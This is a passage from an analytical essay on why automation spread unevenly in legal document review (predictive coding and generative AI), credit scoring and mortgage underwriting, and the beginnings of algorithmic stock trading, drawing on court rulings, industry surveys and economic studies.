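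Grossman and Cormack examined five of the requests. The University of Waterloo had handled four of them with software adapted from spam filtering, and a company called H5 had handled the fifth by writing large numbers of very precise search queries. For the manual review, law students or professional reviewers judged a sample of about 7,000 documents per request, and Grossman and Cormack used the sample to estimate how the reviewers would have done on the whole collection. The teams could appeal any judgment they disagreed with to a senior lawyer, whose decision was final.

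| Request | Documents read by the team | Team's recall / precision | Manual recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | 6,145 | 78% / 91% | 76% / 5% |
| Transactions under one accounting rule | 12,646 | 67% / 88% | 80% / 27% |
| Financial forecasts | 4,369 | 87% / 69% | 25% / 13% |
| Destruction of documents | 20,000 | 76% / 84% | 37% / 26% |
| Football and gambling | 34,446 | 76% / 91% | 79% / 89% |
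| Average | 15,521 | 77% / 85% | 59% / 32% |

The teams read 1.9% of the collection on average. Their advantage in precision was far too large to be due to chance, but their advantage in average recall wasn't statistically significant.

Even a modest error rate is enough to produce the manual precision of 5% for the first request. The figures imply that about 2,500 of the 836,165 documents were relevant. Reviewers who wrongly marked just over 4% of the others as relevant would have handed over about 36,000 irrelevant documents along with 1,900 relevant ones.

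Grossman and Cormack looked at 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had rejected, and judged that 65% of the rejections were plain mistakes and only 4% were open to argument. One reviewer had rejected an email whose writer planned to be shredding until 11am, although the request was for material about destroying documents.

This is good evidence that software-assisted review *can* beat people, but weaker evidence about how well a product bought in 2012 would have worked for a law firm. Grossman and Cormack chose two of the eleven teams because they already knew those teams had done best, and Cormack had worked on the Waterloo entry. They corrected the significance tests for this selection, and the precision result easily remained significant. But a law firm had to choose a vendor without knowing which would do best.

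### What the courts permitted

Courts had increased the amount of document searching well before any judge approved software to do it. In 2003 and 2004, Judge Shira Scheindlin issued several rulings in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a discrimination suit in which the bank's staff had deleted emails. She held that a company must preserve relevant files once it can expect a lawsuit, set out a test for when the requesting side should share the cost of restoring backup tapes, and let the jury assume that the missing emails would have hurt the bank. The rulings gave companies good reason to keep more files and search more of them.

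The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in federal courts, changed in 2006 to cover "electronically stored information." Parties now had to discuss this information early in a case and could object to searching data that was too hard to reach. A December 2015 change added proportionality to the definition of discovery, so a party may demand only what is proportionate to the needs of the case. In a note to that change, the rule-makers encouraged courts and parties to consider new search methods as reliable ones became available, but neither change required anyone to use software.

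Da Silva Moore didn't require predictive coding either. Peck wrote that the plaintiffs had accepted that MSL could use it and were disputing how. Losey, though, remembers them as strenuously opposed, and they did formally object to the whole protocol. The opinion gave five reasons for approval: the parties' agreement, the volume of documents (three million), the weakness of the alternatives, the need to control costs, and the openness of MSL's process. A district judge upheld the decision in April 2012, but as a magistrate judge's ruling it did not bind other courts.

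Most of them followed it. The table shows some of the later disputes, as Peck (2015) summarised them in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A*.

| Case | Who wanted the software | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| *Kleen Products*, 2012 | The side requesting documents | Refused to force the other side, which had already spent over $1 million on keyword searches |
| *EORHB* (the "Hooters" case), 2012 | The judge, unprompted | Told both sides to use it or explain why not, then let the plaintiff, which had few documents, opt out |
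| *Biomet*, 2013 | The side requesting documents | Refused to interfere after the company had used keywords first and software second |
| *Progressive v. Delaney*, 2014 | The side producing documents | Refused, because the parties had already agreed on keywords and manual review |
| *Dynamo Holdings*, 2014 | The side producing documents | Allowed it over the tax authority's objection |

In Rio Tinto, where both sides wanted to use the software, Peck declared it "black letter law" that courts would let a party review its own documents this way. He added that courts shouldn't hold the software to a higher standard than keywords or manual review, because parties might then spend more arguing about the method than they saved by using it.

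Rio Tinto left open whether a court could force a party to use the software if it hadn't yet spent money on another method. The following year, an employee of New York City's Finance Department who was suing the City for discrimination asked the court to make the City use the software. Peck (2016), in *Hyles v. City of New York*, agreed that the software was generally cheaper and better than keywords and would have liked the City to use it. He refused to order it because the party that holds the documents is best placed to choose how to search them, and its search has to be reasonable, not the best possible. Peck allowed that the software might one day be so common that refusing it would be unreasonable, but wrote that this was not yet the case.

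English courts approved the method much later than American courts. In *Pyrrho Investments Ltd v MWB Property Ltd* (Matthews, 2016), a High Court judge accepted it for a case with 17.6 million documents, or 3.1 million after duplicates were removed, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Predictive coding in the disclosure process*. As in Da Silva Moore, the parties had agreed to it. Matthews relied partly on Peck's opinion and saw no factors "of any weight" against approval, according to eDiscovery Law's *For the First Time, English Court Approves Use of Predictive Coding* (2016). Three months later, in *BCA Trading*, another English court approved the software over one party's objection, according to Mondaq's *Acceptance of Predictive Coding in the UK Continues to Grow*.

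So by 2016 a party could almost always choose whether to use the software.

### How much lawyers used it

Nobody seems to have measured use consistently before and after the 2012 ruling, so the log-odds test can't be applied here. The best figure from before the ruling is RAND's, which is that none of the eight companies it studied was using predictive coding for review. RAND also found no publicised case of its use by the end of 2011. But Peck had heard of lawyers who used it, and even if the eight companies had been a random sample, a count of zero would be compatible with a true share as high as 31%.

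The most useful later series comes from eDiscovery Today, a trade blog that has surveyed its readers every year since 2021. In 2021, 31.1% of respondents said they used predictive coding in all or most of their cases. That share was 25.9% in eDiscovery Today's *2022 State of the Industry Report is Now Available* (2022) and 34.4% in eDiscovery Today (2026). Over the last four of those years, the share who used it in very few or none of their cases fell from 36.3% to 26.9%.

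If 1% of the same kind of respondents were using it this heavily in 2012, reaching 31% by 2021 would mean that the log-odds rose by about 0.4 a year. That's less than half the rate in Fannie Mae's loan figures for 1997–2000, but it's still a reasonable rate for an S-curve. Losey's disappointment partly reflects high expectations. After 2021 the growth nearly stops, with the log-odds rising by only 0.03 a year.

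These surveys are imprecise. Even if the 559 respondents to the 2026 survey were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 4 points either way, so the 2021 and 2026 figures are hard to tell apart. The respondents were instead drawn from followers of a blog about electronic discovery, and 37.4% of them work for companies that sell software or services for it, compared with 30.1% at law firms and 11.8% at corporations. Small firms that handle a few lawsuits a year with keyword searches probably aren't represented, so the true share across all litigation is very likely lower.

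Survey results also depend on the question asked. In ComplexDiscovery's *Predictive Coding Technologies and Protocols Survey* (2021), 80% of respondents said they used predictive coding at least 5% of the time. In that autumn's edition, 95% used technology-assisted review for more than one kind of task, according to eDiscovery Today's *Here's the Fall 2021 Predictive Coding Survey Results from Complex Discovery* (2021). A survey about predictive coding attracts people who use it. But the gap between 80% and 31.1% in the same year may also reflect a real difference in use, if most specialists use the software sometimes and only a minority use it routinely.

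The surveys' sponsors have interests too. EDRM, an industry group that sets standards for electronic discovery, has backed the eDiscovery Today series since the start, according to Legal IT Professionals' *EDRM Announces eDiscovery Today 2021 State of the Industry Report*. Two software vendors, IPRO and ZyLAB, worked with a professional association on ACEDS's *2021 State of AI Adoption in eDiscovery* (2021), a survey of 184 practitioners. Sponsorship affects who hears about a survey and which questions they see, though it doesn't make the answers false.

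### Why permission moved so few lawyers

RAND listed several barriers to using the software and thought the lack of court guidance was "perhaps most important". The Da Silva Moore ruling provided such guidance a few weeks before RAND's study came out, too late to be included in its research. Use of the software did not surge afterward, so either the other barriers mattered more or the ruling removed less doubt than RAND had hoped.

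One of those obstacles was that law firms billing by the hour earn less when software reads the documents. RAND cited a study by the software company Equivio in which predictive coding would have cut lawyers' review hours by about 80%. That gives a law firm a strong reason to avoid the subject. But clients pay the bills, and the legal departments at the companies RAND studied were already moving first-pass review from their usual law firms to vendors and cheaper specialists. Hourly billing also can't explain Hyles, where the City's reviewers were salaried staff. The City would have had to pay for software to save hours that cost it nothing extra.

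Companies also worried about having to disclose their method. MSL promised to show the plaintiffs every document it used to train the software, including irrelevant ones (but not privileged ones). Few companies would want to give an opponent emails that it had no right to see. Judges disagreed about whether to require this. One ordered full access to the seed set (the starting documents), while the judge in Biomet could find no authority for doing so. Continuous active learning should have eased the problem, because the choice of starting documents matters much less. By spring 2021, 93% of ComplexDiscovery's respondents were using active learning. Since heavy use barely grew over the next five years, arguments about seed sets probably held lawyers back more in the early years than later.

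Some lawyers didn't trust the software, worrying that it would miss a damning email or let a privileged one through. In an article that ComplexDiscovery excerpted, Losey recalled that Da Silva Moore was the first predictive coding case for everyone on the team except the vendor. Manual reviewers also make many errors, but a lawyer who follows the usual practice is less likely to be blamed for them. RAND thought few lawyers would want to defend a predictive coding strategy in court, "especially when no one else seems to be using it". If so, each new user should make the next one more comfortable, and adoption might have spread quickly if enough firms had started at once.

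The size of the case probably explains more than any of these. In the Da Silva Moore procedure, people had to read about 12,300 documents before anyone could rely on the scores: the two random samples, the 4,000 documents from the plaintiffs' keywords, and seven rounds of 500. That is 0.4% of three million emails. In a case with 20,000 emails, the same steps would mean reading around 60% of them, and it would be easier to read the rest too. RAND thought the software was most useful for collections at least as large as those in its sample.

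Most lawsuits are much smaller than that. If every lawyer used the software in every big case and no small ones, few would be using it in "all or most" of their cases. The surveys' plateau of about a third could therefore mean that the software has already spread to most cases where it is worth its cost. This fits the probit model, in which institutions adopt a technology once their volume justifies the cost. The fit is imperfect because continuous active learning needs much less preparation and should have made the software worthwhile in smaller cases.

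Finally, no court made anyone use the software. A lender that wanted to sell loans to Fannie Mae had to deal with its system, but litigation had no gatekeeper with comparable power. Peck might have become one by ruling the other way in Hyles. Courts would consider requiring the software only once it was widely used, but a requirement was one of the things that might have led to wide use. Use could therefore stay low for a long time even where the software is better and cheaper.

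The legal change can also be read as gradual. Legal doubt shrank over the three years after February 2012 as courts in different states reached the same view, and Peck called the law settled only in 2015. If firms were waiting for different amounts of certainty, as the argument about the value of waiting suggests, they would have adopted at different times, and use would have risen gradually rather than suddenly.

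### Generative AI in document review

Since about 2023, lawyers have also been able to use generative AI for document review. A lawyer describes in ordinary language what counts as relevant, and a language model sorts the documents accordingly. This method needs no seed set, but lawyers still have to check samples of the model's decisions to estimate recall.

The reported uptake is much faster. In ComplexDiscovery's *Confidence cools, commitment holds* (2026), 69.39% of respondents said their organisations had put generative AI into use, up from 39.34% in autumn 2024, a rise of 1.25 in the log-odds in about a year and a half. However, the 2026 figure comes from 49 people, so even with a random sample the margin of error would be about 13 points. The mix of respondents also changed, but this probably doesn't explain the rise, because software and service providers, who you'd expect to be early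 users, fell from 51% of the sample to 33%.

The figure measures adoption for any purpose. Routine use is much less common: in eDiscovery Today's 2026 survey, 17.7% of respondents used generative AI in all or most of their cases, about half the share who used predictive coding that often. They used it for many different tasks, and summarising documents that people have already reviewed doesn't automate any decision. So the surveys show that organisations in this field adopted generative AI quickly, but they don't yet show that it decides which documents the other side gets to see.

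Still, 17.7% about three years after the launch of ChatGPT is a lot for a profession known for its caution, and it's hard to attribute that to a legal change. The courts' earlier reasoning already seems to cover generative AI, because it rests on a party's right to choose its own search method and not on how the software works. In 2025, federal rule-makers proposed a rule for machine-generated evidence, but it covers what a party can present at trial. Peck held in 2012 that the rules on expert evidence don't apply to the way lawyers search for documents.

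Law firms still bill by the hour, and accuracy is still the most common worry, cited by 30.61% of ComplexDiscovery's respondents. If these older obstacles were enough to stop lawyers from using software, they should have stopped generative AI too. The effort needed to start has fallen, however, which supports the explanation based on small cases. Publicity around AI has also changed, and some firms may have bought it to look modern. Only 6.12% of respondents (three people) named cost savings as the main benefit, while 48.98% named better services or products.

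Cheaper document review may not make lawsuits cheaper. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that opposing sides turn the savings into more discovery. A party can request more documents to burden its opponent, and the opponent can bury the useful ones among thousands that don't matter. Each side gains by making the case more expensive for the other, since the side with higher costs tends to settle on worse terms. Judges might allow the larger requests, because a request that was disproportionate at $5 a document may be reasonable at 50 cents.

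As evidence, Curl and colleagues cite the average litigation costs of Fortune 200 companies, which rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, even though digital files were easier to search than paper. They acknowledge that the evidence on discovery is too thin to show what digitisation caused. The figures also predate court approval of predictive coding, so they can't show what happened to the savings from it. The argument explains high costs better than it explains slow adoption, because a party that receives two million documents from an opponent has good reason to sort them with software and doesn't need a judge's permission to do so.

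## What made automated credit decisions spread in the 1990s?

U.S. law had defined acceptable credit scoring by the late 1970s. Yet in the early 1990s people still judged most mortgage applications, and almost no bank scored loans to small businesses. By 2002, software was underwriting about three-quarters of new mortgages. The law on scoring changed little in between, so legal change can't explain most of the spread.

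### How a credit score works

A credit score is a number that estimates how likely a borrower is to repay. To build one, a lender or a specialist company takes records of past loans, marks each as repaid or defaulted, and looks for facts in the original applications that differ between the two groups.

Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 past borrowers repaid and 1,000 defaulted, so the odds of repayment are 9 to 1. If 60% of those who repaid owned their homes, compared with 30% of those who defaulted, then owning a home doubles the odds and renting multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, or 0.57. If 10% of those who repaid had missed a payment on another debt in the year before they applied, compared with 40% of those who defaulted, then a missed payment divides the odds by four and a clean record multiplies them by 1.5.

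| Applicant | Odds of repayment | Chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| Homeowner, clean record | 27 to 1 | 4% |
| Renter, clean record | 7.7 to 1 | 11% |
| Homeowner, missed payment | 4.5 to 1 | 18% |
| Renter, missed payment | 1.3 to 1 | 44% |

A lender that earns $200 on a repaid loan and loses $1,000 on a default breaks even when the odds of repayment are 5 to 1, so it should accept the first two applicants and refuse the others. Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions, so a clerk or a computer can give points for each answer and compare the total with a cut-off.

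Facts about borrowers overlap, so simply multiplying their effects can count some of the same evidence twice, as when renters also miss payments more often. Modellers therefore usually estimate all the weights together in a regression. The records also cover only people whom lenders accepted in the past, so the score is least reliable for the kinds of people they used to refuse.

The best-known credit score, the FICO score, is named after the company Fair, Isaac. The three national credit bureaus each calculate it from their own files, so one person can have three different scores (Pafenberg, 2004, *The Single-Family Mortgage Industry in the Internet Era*, a study for the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac). A mortgage score adds facts about the loan, such as the size of the deposit.

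### Consumer credit and the 1974 Act

Fair Isaac sold its first scoring system in 1958, to a consumer finance company. Consumer credit suited the method because lenders made large numbers of similar loans, each too small to justify much of an employee's time. But a lender needed thousands of its own past loans to build its own scorecard, so scoring was worthwhile mainly for large lenders. The first modern FICO score appeared only in 1989. Any lender could buy it from a credit bureau without having data of its own, which must have made scoring worthwhile for smaller lenders.

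Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 extended it to race, religion, age and other grounds. Age helps to predict default, so Congress made an exception for scoring. A lender could count age in a system that was "empirically derived" and "demonstrably and statistically sound", as long as the system didn't mark down elderly applicants. Regulation B, the Federal Reserve's rules under the Act, set out four conditions for such a system:

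1. It compares creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period.
2. Its purpose is to judge creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests.
3. Its developers build and validate it by accepted statistical methods.
4. The lender revalidates it from time to time.

Regulation B classed every method other than statistically sound credit scoring as "judgmental". A loan officer using a judgmental method could consider age only where it affected another part of creditworthiness, such as how soon an applicant's income would fall at retirement.

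This gave lenders who used scores a definition to point to if someone accused them of discrimination. The Act also made lenders explain refusals, and a scorecard shows which answers lost an applicant points. But the Act barred lenders from scoring some facts they had been using, including sex and marital status.

No survey seems to have measured the use of scoring consistently before and after the Act, so its effect on consumer lending is unknown. The Act also covers mortgages and business loans, so scoring had the same legal standing there from the 1970s, but lenders in those markets barely used it for another fifteen years. The Act may have sped up scoring where it was already spreading, but it wasn't enough to start it in those markets.

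### Small-business loans

Banks had thought business loans were too varied, and their paperwork too inconsistent, for credit scoring. In the 1990s analysts found that the owner's personal credit history predicts well whether a small firm will repay, especially on loans under $100,000. Banks could get that history from a credit bureau and add a few facts about the business.

The best evidence on how automated credit decisions spread is a January 1998 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which asked the 200 largest American banking organisations whether they used credit scoring for small-business loans and when they had started. *The Diffusion of Financial Innovations* (Akhavein, Frame and White, 2001) analyses 95 of the 99 responses. Of those 95 organisations, 55 had adopted scoring by June 1997. The first three columns of the table below come from the survey, and the others are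 calculated from them.

| Year | New adopters | Total | Share of the 95 | Share of remaining banks that adopted | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 1 | 1 | 1% | 1% | −4.5 |
| 1993 | 2 | 3 | 3% | 2% | −3.4 |
| 1994 | 6 | 9 | 9% | 7% | −2.3 |
| 1995 | 9 | 18 | 19% | 10% | −1.5 |
| 1996 | 28 | 46 | 48% | 36% | −0.1 |
| 1997, to June | 9 | 55 | 58% | 18% | 0.3 |

The jump in adoption in 1996 was roughly what an ordinary S-curve would have produced. Only nine banks adopted scoring before 1995, and 28 did so in 1996 alone. Extending a straight line through the log-odds of adoption for 1992 to 1995 gives a total of 40 banks by the end of 1996 and 52 or 53 by the following June, compared with actual totals of 46 and 55. The difference could easily be chance, since the first two points on the line are based on three banks.

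To find out which banks adopted first, Akhavein and colleagues estimated how a bank's hazard rate, its chance of adopting at a given time if it had not already done so, depended on its characteristics at that time. Because adoption was visibly speeding up, they used a Weibull model, which assumes that the hazard rate changes as a power of time. They estimated the power at about 1.7, so the hazard rate roughly triples each time the elapsed time doubles.

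They tested eleven characteristics, including a bank's profitability, the importance of small-business lending to it, the concentration of its local markets, and its chief executive's education and years in the job. Only two showed a detectable effect. Other things equal, a bank twice the size of another took about 13% less time to adopt, and banks in the New York Federal Reserve district took about 31% less time than banks elsewhere. Both results are weak. If size made no difference, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 6% of the time. For New York the figure is 9%, and the sample included only seven New York banks.

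Akhavein and colleagues expected banks to move early in New York, because of Wall Street, and in San Francisco, because Fair Isaac was based nearby, since people who could build such models were concentrated in those places. The New York result fits this expectation, but the twelve banks in the San Francisco district were no faster than the rest.

A second method, a tobit regression on how many years each bank had been using credit scoring, also showed that larger banks started earlier. The regression showed that organisations made up of many separately chartered banks started later, perhaps because they left lending decisions to local managers, who would have less use for a central formula.

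The size result fits the probit model, but it doesn't rule out imitation. The hazard model includes no measure of how many other banks had adopted scoring, and a hazard rate that rises with time could come from banks copying each other or from scoring getting cheaper or better.

Small-business credit scoring was improving in at least one way. A single bank sees few defaults on small-business loans, so in 1995 Fair Isaac began selling a model built from the pooled records of many banks. The timing is consistent with this model helping scoring spread, since a bank might well need a year to buy, test and install it. But Akhavein and colleagues mention Fair Isaac only as the largest seller of scoring models and didn't analyse which product each bank used. There is also no clear break in the log-odds of adoption after 1995. The pooled model may have kept an existing trend going, or brought in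 banks that would otherwise have stopped it by not adopting, and the survey data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

The survey also measured only adoption, so the depth of use at these banks is unknown.

### Why mortgage lenders wanted software

Unlike small-business lenders, mortgage lenders face refinancing booms. When interest rates fall, millions of homeowners apply to replace their old loans with cheaper ones, and lenders suddenly need far more underwriters. Countrywide, a large mortgage company, began building its own automated underwriting system in 1991 because an earlier boom had left it with a "serious shortage of qualified underwriters", according to Johnson and Tzur-Ilan. Few lenders had such a system when the next boom came in 1992 and 1993. The resulting backlogs gave the others a reason to invest in one, but there was almost nothing for most of them to buy.

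Countrywide's developers watched expert underwriters and tried to turn their decisions into rules. This approach failed because the software made the same mistakes as the underwriters, only faster, according to *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2018). Underwriters handled easy cases by rule but used intuition for the marginal ones, and their intuition wasn't very good. Mortgage defaults are rare, so no underwriter saw enough of them to learn how much a low deposit matters compared with, say, a patchy credit record.

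The alternative was to estimate the risks from large sets of past loans. Freddie Mac did this and put the results into a one-page worksheet that adds and subtracts "risk units", with a limit of 15 for an acceptable loan. Foote and colleagues apply it to invented borrowers. One has a 10% deposit, a FICO score above 790 and debt payments that take more than half of income. The high debts add 30 units and the high score subtracts 16, so the loan passes with 14. Another has the same deposit and modest debts but a score of 640, which adds 17 units, so the loan fails. A traditional underwriter, who normally looked for debt payments below 36% of income, might well have decided both cases the other way.

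Freddie Mac compared the two methods on about 1,000 loans it had bought from one lender under a programme for buyers who couldn't meet its usual terms. Scoring 700 of them with the worksheet took a few hours, and underwriters then spent six months reviewing all 1,000. Each method approved about half, but often not the same loans. Over the next three years, the loans the worksheet had rejected were nine times as likely to fall 30 days behind as those it had approved, and almost three times as likely to end in foreclosure. The loans the underwriters had rejected did almost exactly as well as those they had approved.

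Freddie Mac was testing its own product on loans from a single lender, and these borrowers were harder to judge than most. Even so, the gap is too wide for a modest bias to explain.

Later versions of the software approved many more loans. Foote and colleagues report how two versions of Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector would have treated the same group:

| Who decided | Share approved | Serious arrears among approved loans, relative to the whole group |
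|---|---|---|
| Human underwriters | 52% | 1.04 |
| Loan Prospector, 1995 version | 45% | about 0.2 |
| Loan Prospector, 2000 version | 87% | 0.70 |

The software did more than save lenders labour. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared early users with similar lenders and found that automation shortened the time from application to closing by only three or four days. It had a larger effect on who could borrow. In the mid-1990s Loan Prospector sometimes approved borrowers whose debt payments took as much as 72% of their income, if they had other strengths such as a large deposit. A lender without the software would have had to turn such people away or find another buyer for the loan.

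### Two gatekeepers

Mortgage insurers had been working on statistical scoring since the 1980s and were using it by the early 1990s, but few lenders took it up. Pafenberg dates the change to the middle of the decade, when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began offering lenders their own underwriting software. Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector and Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter both came out in 1995. In February of that year, Freddie Mac started requiring lenders to collect FICO scores. In a July letter, it suggested a basic review for borrowers above 660, a fuller one for those between 620 and 660, and great caution for those below 620. In its own data, borrowers below 620 had been more than 18 times as likely to face foreclosure as those above 660. Fannie Mae recommended the same cut-offs within a few months.

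The two companies had this influence because lenders wanted to be able to sell their loans. A loan that didn't meet the companies' standards was worth less, so even lenders that planned to keep their loans tended to follow the standards.

A lender's choice of system depended largely on which company it already sold loans to. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that, among 27 of the first users, the share of loans a lender had sold to Freddie Mac was the only characteristic that clearly predicted whether it chose Loan Prospector. A manager at Fleet Mortgage, which sold about 60% of its business to Fannie Mae, said, "It is impractical for us to have two AU systems".

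This is good evidence that Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae shaped which software lenders used, but weaker evidence about how fast lenders adopted it. Pafenberg writes that both companies soon required their lenders to use such tools, but in practice they kept buying loans that people had underwritten. Lenders needed the software only for loans that broke the published rules but met the software's unpublished ones, so a lender that kept using its own underwriters could still sell the companies ordinary loans.

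### Why it took years

The software was expensive. In November 1995 an approval from Loan Prospector cost about $400, so a lender that got 5,000 approvals a year would have paid $2 million, plus the cost of equipment and training. Several lenders said they weren't yet saving any money. One said in 1997, "We love LP, but it's still not cost-effective."

The software also didn't connect well with lenders' other computer systems. Each company used its own data standards, and many lenders couldn't pass results on to the systems that handled the rest of the loan. Some therefore ran applications through the software only after staff had done much of the work it was supposed to save.

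The rivalry between the two companies was a third obstacle. Freddie Mac wouldn't accept an approval from Desktop Underwriter, and Fannie Mae wouldn't accept one from Loan Prospector, so a lender that wanted to offer a loan to both had to run it through both systems and pay twice. Choosing one system tied the lender more closely to one buyer, and Johnson and Tzur-Ilan suggest that some lenders put off adopting either for that reason. This resembles a split between two incompatible systems, except that a lender gained mainly from access to a buyer, not from other lenders using the same software.

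### The boom of 1998

In the first half of 1997, less than a quarter of eligible loans went through either system. The table shows the share of each company's purchased loans that had gone through its own system. The figures come from annual reports tabulated by Johnson and Tzur-Ilan.

| Year | Fannie Mae (Desktop Underwriter) | Freddie Mac (Loan Prospector) |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 9% | 22% |
| 1998 | 22% | 36% |
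| 1999 | 39% | 50% |
| 2000 | 56% | 56% |
| 2001 | 59% | 62% |
| 2002 | 60% | 60% |

Interest rates fell in 1998 and refinancing surged again, but this time lenders could buy underwriting software. A lender short of underwriters could run the easy applications through it and keep its staff for the difficult ones. One lender had predicted this two years earlier, saying the systems didn't save money yet but could "decrease your cost in volatile periods".

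Desktop Underwriter's share of the loans Fannie Mae bought rose from 9% to 22% that year, and lending also rose sharply. If the number of loans Fannie Mae bought had only doubled, nearly five times as many would have gone through the software.

The software's share grew more steadily. At Fannie Mae it rose 13 percentage points in 1998 and 17 in each of the next two years, and at Freddie Mac it rose 14 points in both 1998 and 1999. By 2000 interest rates had gone back up and refinancing had fallen sharply. If the backlog had been the only reason to use the software, its share should have stopped growing or fallen that year, but at Fannie Mae it had one of its two largest gains.

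This has at least two possible explanations. Adoption may have been on a steady path that the boom didn't much affect. Or the boom may have pushed lenders to pay the one-off costs of installation and training, after which they had no reason to go back and used the software for more and more of their loans. In that case, the cost shock mattered a lot even though it left no spike in the annual figures. Desktop Underwriter also changed at about the same time. It had at first only automated Fannie Mae's existing rules, but around 1997 it adopted statistical ones like Freddie Mac's, which would have made it more attractive with or without a boom.

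The figures are also unreliable. During 1999 Freddie Mac said that more than 75% of its purchases went through Loan Prospector, but its annual report gave 50% for the year. Pafenberg dates Fannie Mae's 59% to 1999 rather than 2001, which would mean a much faster rise and an earlier plateau. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan's series is more plausible because it rises steadily, but a disagreement this large shows how easily one wrong date could create or hide a jump.

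The plateau near 60% understates automation because some large lenders used other software. According to Pafenberg, more than 90% of the largest lenders had some automated system in 2002. That year, 73% of lenders used Loan Prospector and 69% used Desktop Underwriter, so many had both despite the cost.

### Was it quick or gradual?

Foote and colleagues write that lenders embraced the new systems so quickly because the systems were cheap, accurate and unbiased. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan call the adoption gradual and criticise a 2019 version of Foote and colleagues' work for assuming that lenders adopted the software as soon as it came out.

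The disagreement is mainly about house prices. If software lets people borrow more, prices should rise once lenders adopt it. Foote and colleagues expected easier credit to matter most in poorer areas, but found that prices there rose no faster in the late 1990s than in richer areas of the same cities. They concluded that the technology had no large effect on prices.

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan answer that the software helped borrowers at every income level, so poorer areas needn't have stood out. They compared the first lenders to use Loan Prospector, which applied the new statistical rules from the start, with the first to use Desktop Underwriter, which didn't. After adoption, the share of loans larger than 2.5 times the borrower's income rose about 2 percentage points more among Loan Prospector users, from an average of 22%. The effect was no larger for low-income borrowers. Prices also rose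 faster where these lenders had more of the market.

They combined this price effect with the yearly usage figures and calculated that the software could account for a 16% rise in national house prices between 1993 and 2005. If adoption had been immediate, the calculated rise would have come too early, while gradual adoption matches the national pattern better. They warn that the estimate relies on strong assumptions, above all that later adopters had the same effect as the first ones. The match with house prices is poor evidence that adoption was gradual, since many other things moved prices in those years.

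The usage figures are much better evidence, and they support Johnson and Tzur-Ilan. Five years after the software's release, a little over half of the two companies' loans were going through it. Adoption wasn't immediate, but it was very quick compared with that of the automatic telephone switchboard, which may be all that "quickly" meant.

Foote and colleagues found that the link between people's incomes and the size of their mortgages weakened steadily from 1990 until the early 2000s. If software had been the only cause, the weakening should have started around 1995 and sped up after 1997. Credit scores and looser manual rules may have started the change before the software spread, and the software may then have continued it.

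### New scores in an old system

In 2023, Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's underwriting systems handled around two-thirds of new American mortgages, including loans that neither company bought. Recent changes have mostly been to which credit scores the companies accept.

For decades Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accepted only one model, now known as Classic FICO. In 2018 Congress told their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), to set up a process for approving others. According to FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026), the agency approved two newer models in October 2022, FICO 10T and the three credit bureaus' VantageScore 4.0. It planned to require lenders to supply both scores, but in January 2025, after industry complaints, it dropped the target date of late 2025. In July 2025 it announced that lenders could choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore instead.

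The companies began accepting VantageScore from a limited group of lenders in spring 2026. MBA Newslink's *FHFA, HUD Announce Next Steps for VantageScore 4.0, FICO 10T Adoption* reports 21 lenders, while *Pulte targets FICO 'monopolies' while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026) describes a pilot of 50 lenders that started on 1 May. During the pilot, lenders used the score in more than 9% of the mortgages that the companies packaged into securities. On 9 September the companies began accepting the score from every approved lender, and that month 37% of conventional loan applications in Desktop Underwriter included a VantageScore.

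VantageScore spread far faster than anything did in the 1990s. Fannie Mae's share took about two years to go from 9% to 39%, while VantageScore made a similar gain in a few months. One VantageScore figure counts loans and the other counts applications, so the comparison is rough. Switching was easy because lenders already had the software and only had to order a different score with it. Pricing had also changed. Lenders had been required to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before calculating the loan's fees, but the companies dropped that rule for loans settled from 1 October. Most people who applied in September would have settled after that date.

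The 37% probably overstates how much lenders rely on the new score. An application can include both scores, and Pennymac, a large lender, requires both for loans it buys from other lenders under the new model. Lenders may also choose between the scores loan by loan, which gives them a reason to order both and use the better one. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage described borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708, a gap large enough to save them thousands of dollars. For borrowers with long credit histories, the FICO score can be the higher one.

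FICO 10T is further behind. Liezel Once (2026) reports in *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* that a few lenders will deliver the first loans with it in December 2027 and that most will be able to use it by September 2028, though the agency says these dates could change. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages mainly for buyers with small deposits, will accept both new models from January 2027. On this schedule, FICO 10T, which the regulator approved in 2022, will come into general use ten years after the 2018 law. Lenders could adopt VantageScore within weeks once the companies accepted it, but until then the law alone changed almost nothing about how lenders scored the loans they meant to sell.

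## What turned stock trading over to algorithms?

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac changed how lenders worked by changing which loans they would accept. In the American stock market, the exchanges and their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), had similar power, and they rewrote the rules of trading several times between 1998 and 2007. Over about the same decade, algorithmic trading grew from almost nothing to an estimated third of American volume, as Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld reported in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2007). Because the rules and the technology changed together, it takes some care to tell which drove the other.

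### Matching orders and choosing them

A computer can take over two jobs in a market. The first is matching buyers with sellers. Suppose sellers have offered 300 shares at $20.01 and 500 at $20.02, and someone sends an order to buy 400 at the best available price. A matching program gives the buyer 300 shares at the lower price and 100 at the higher one. The standing offers are called limit orders, and the list of them is the order book.

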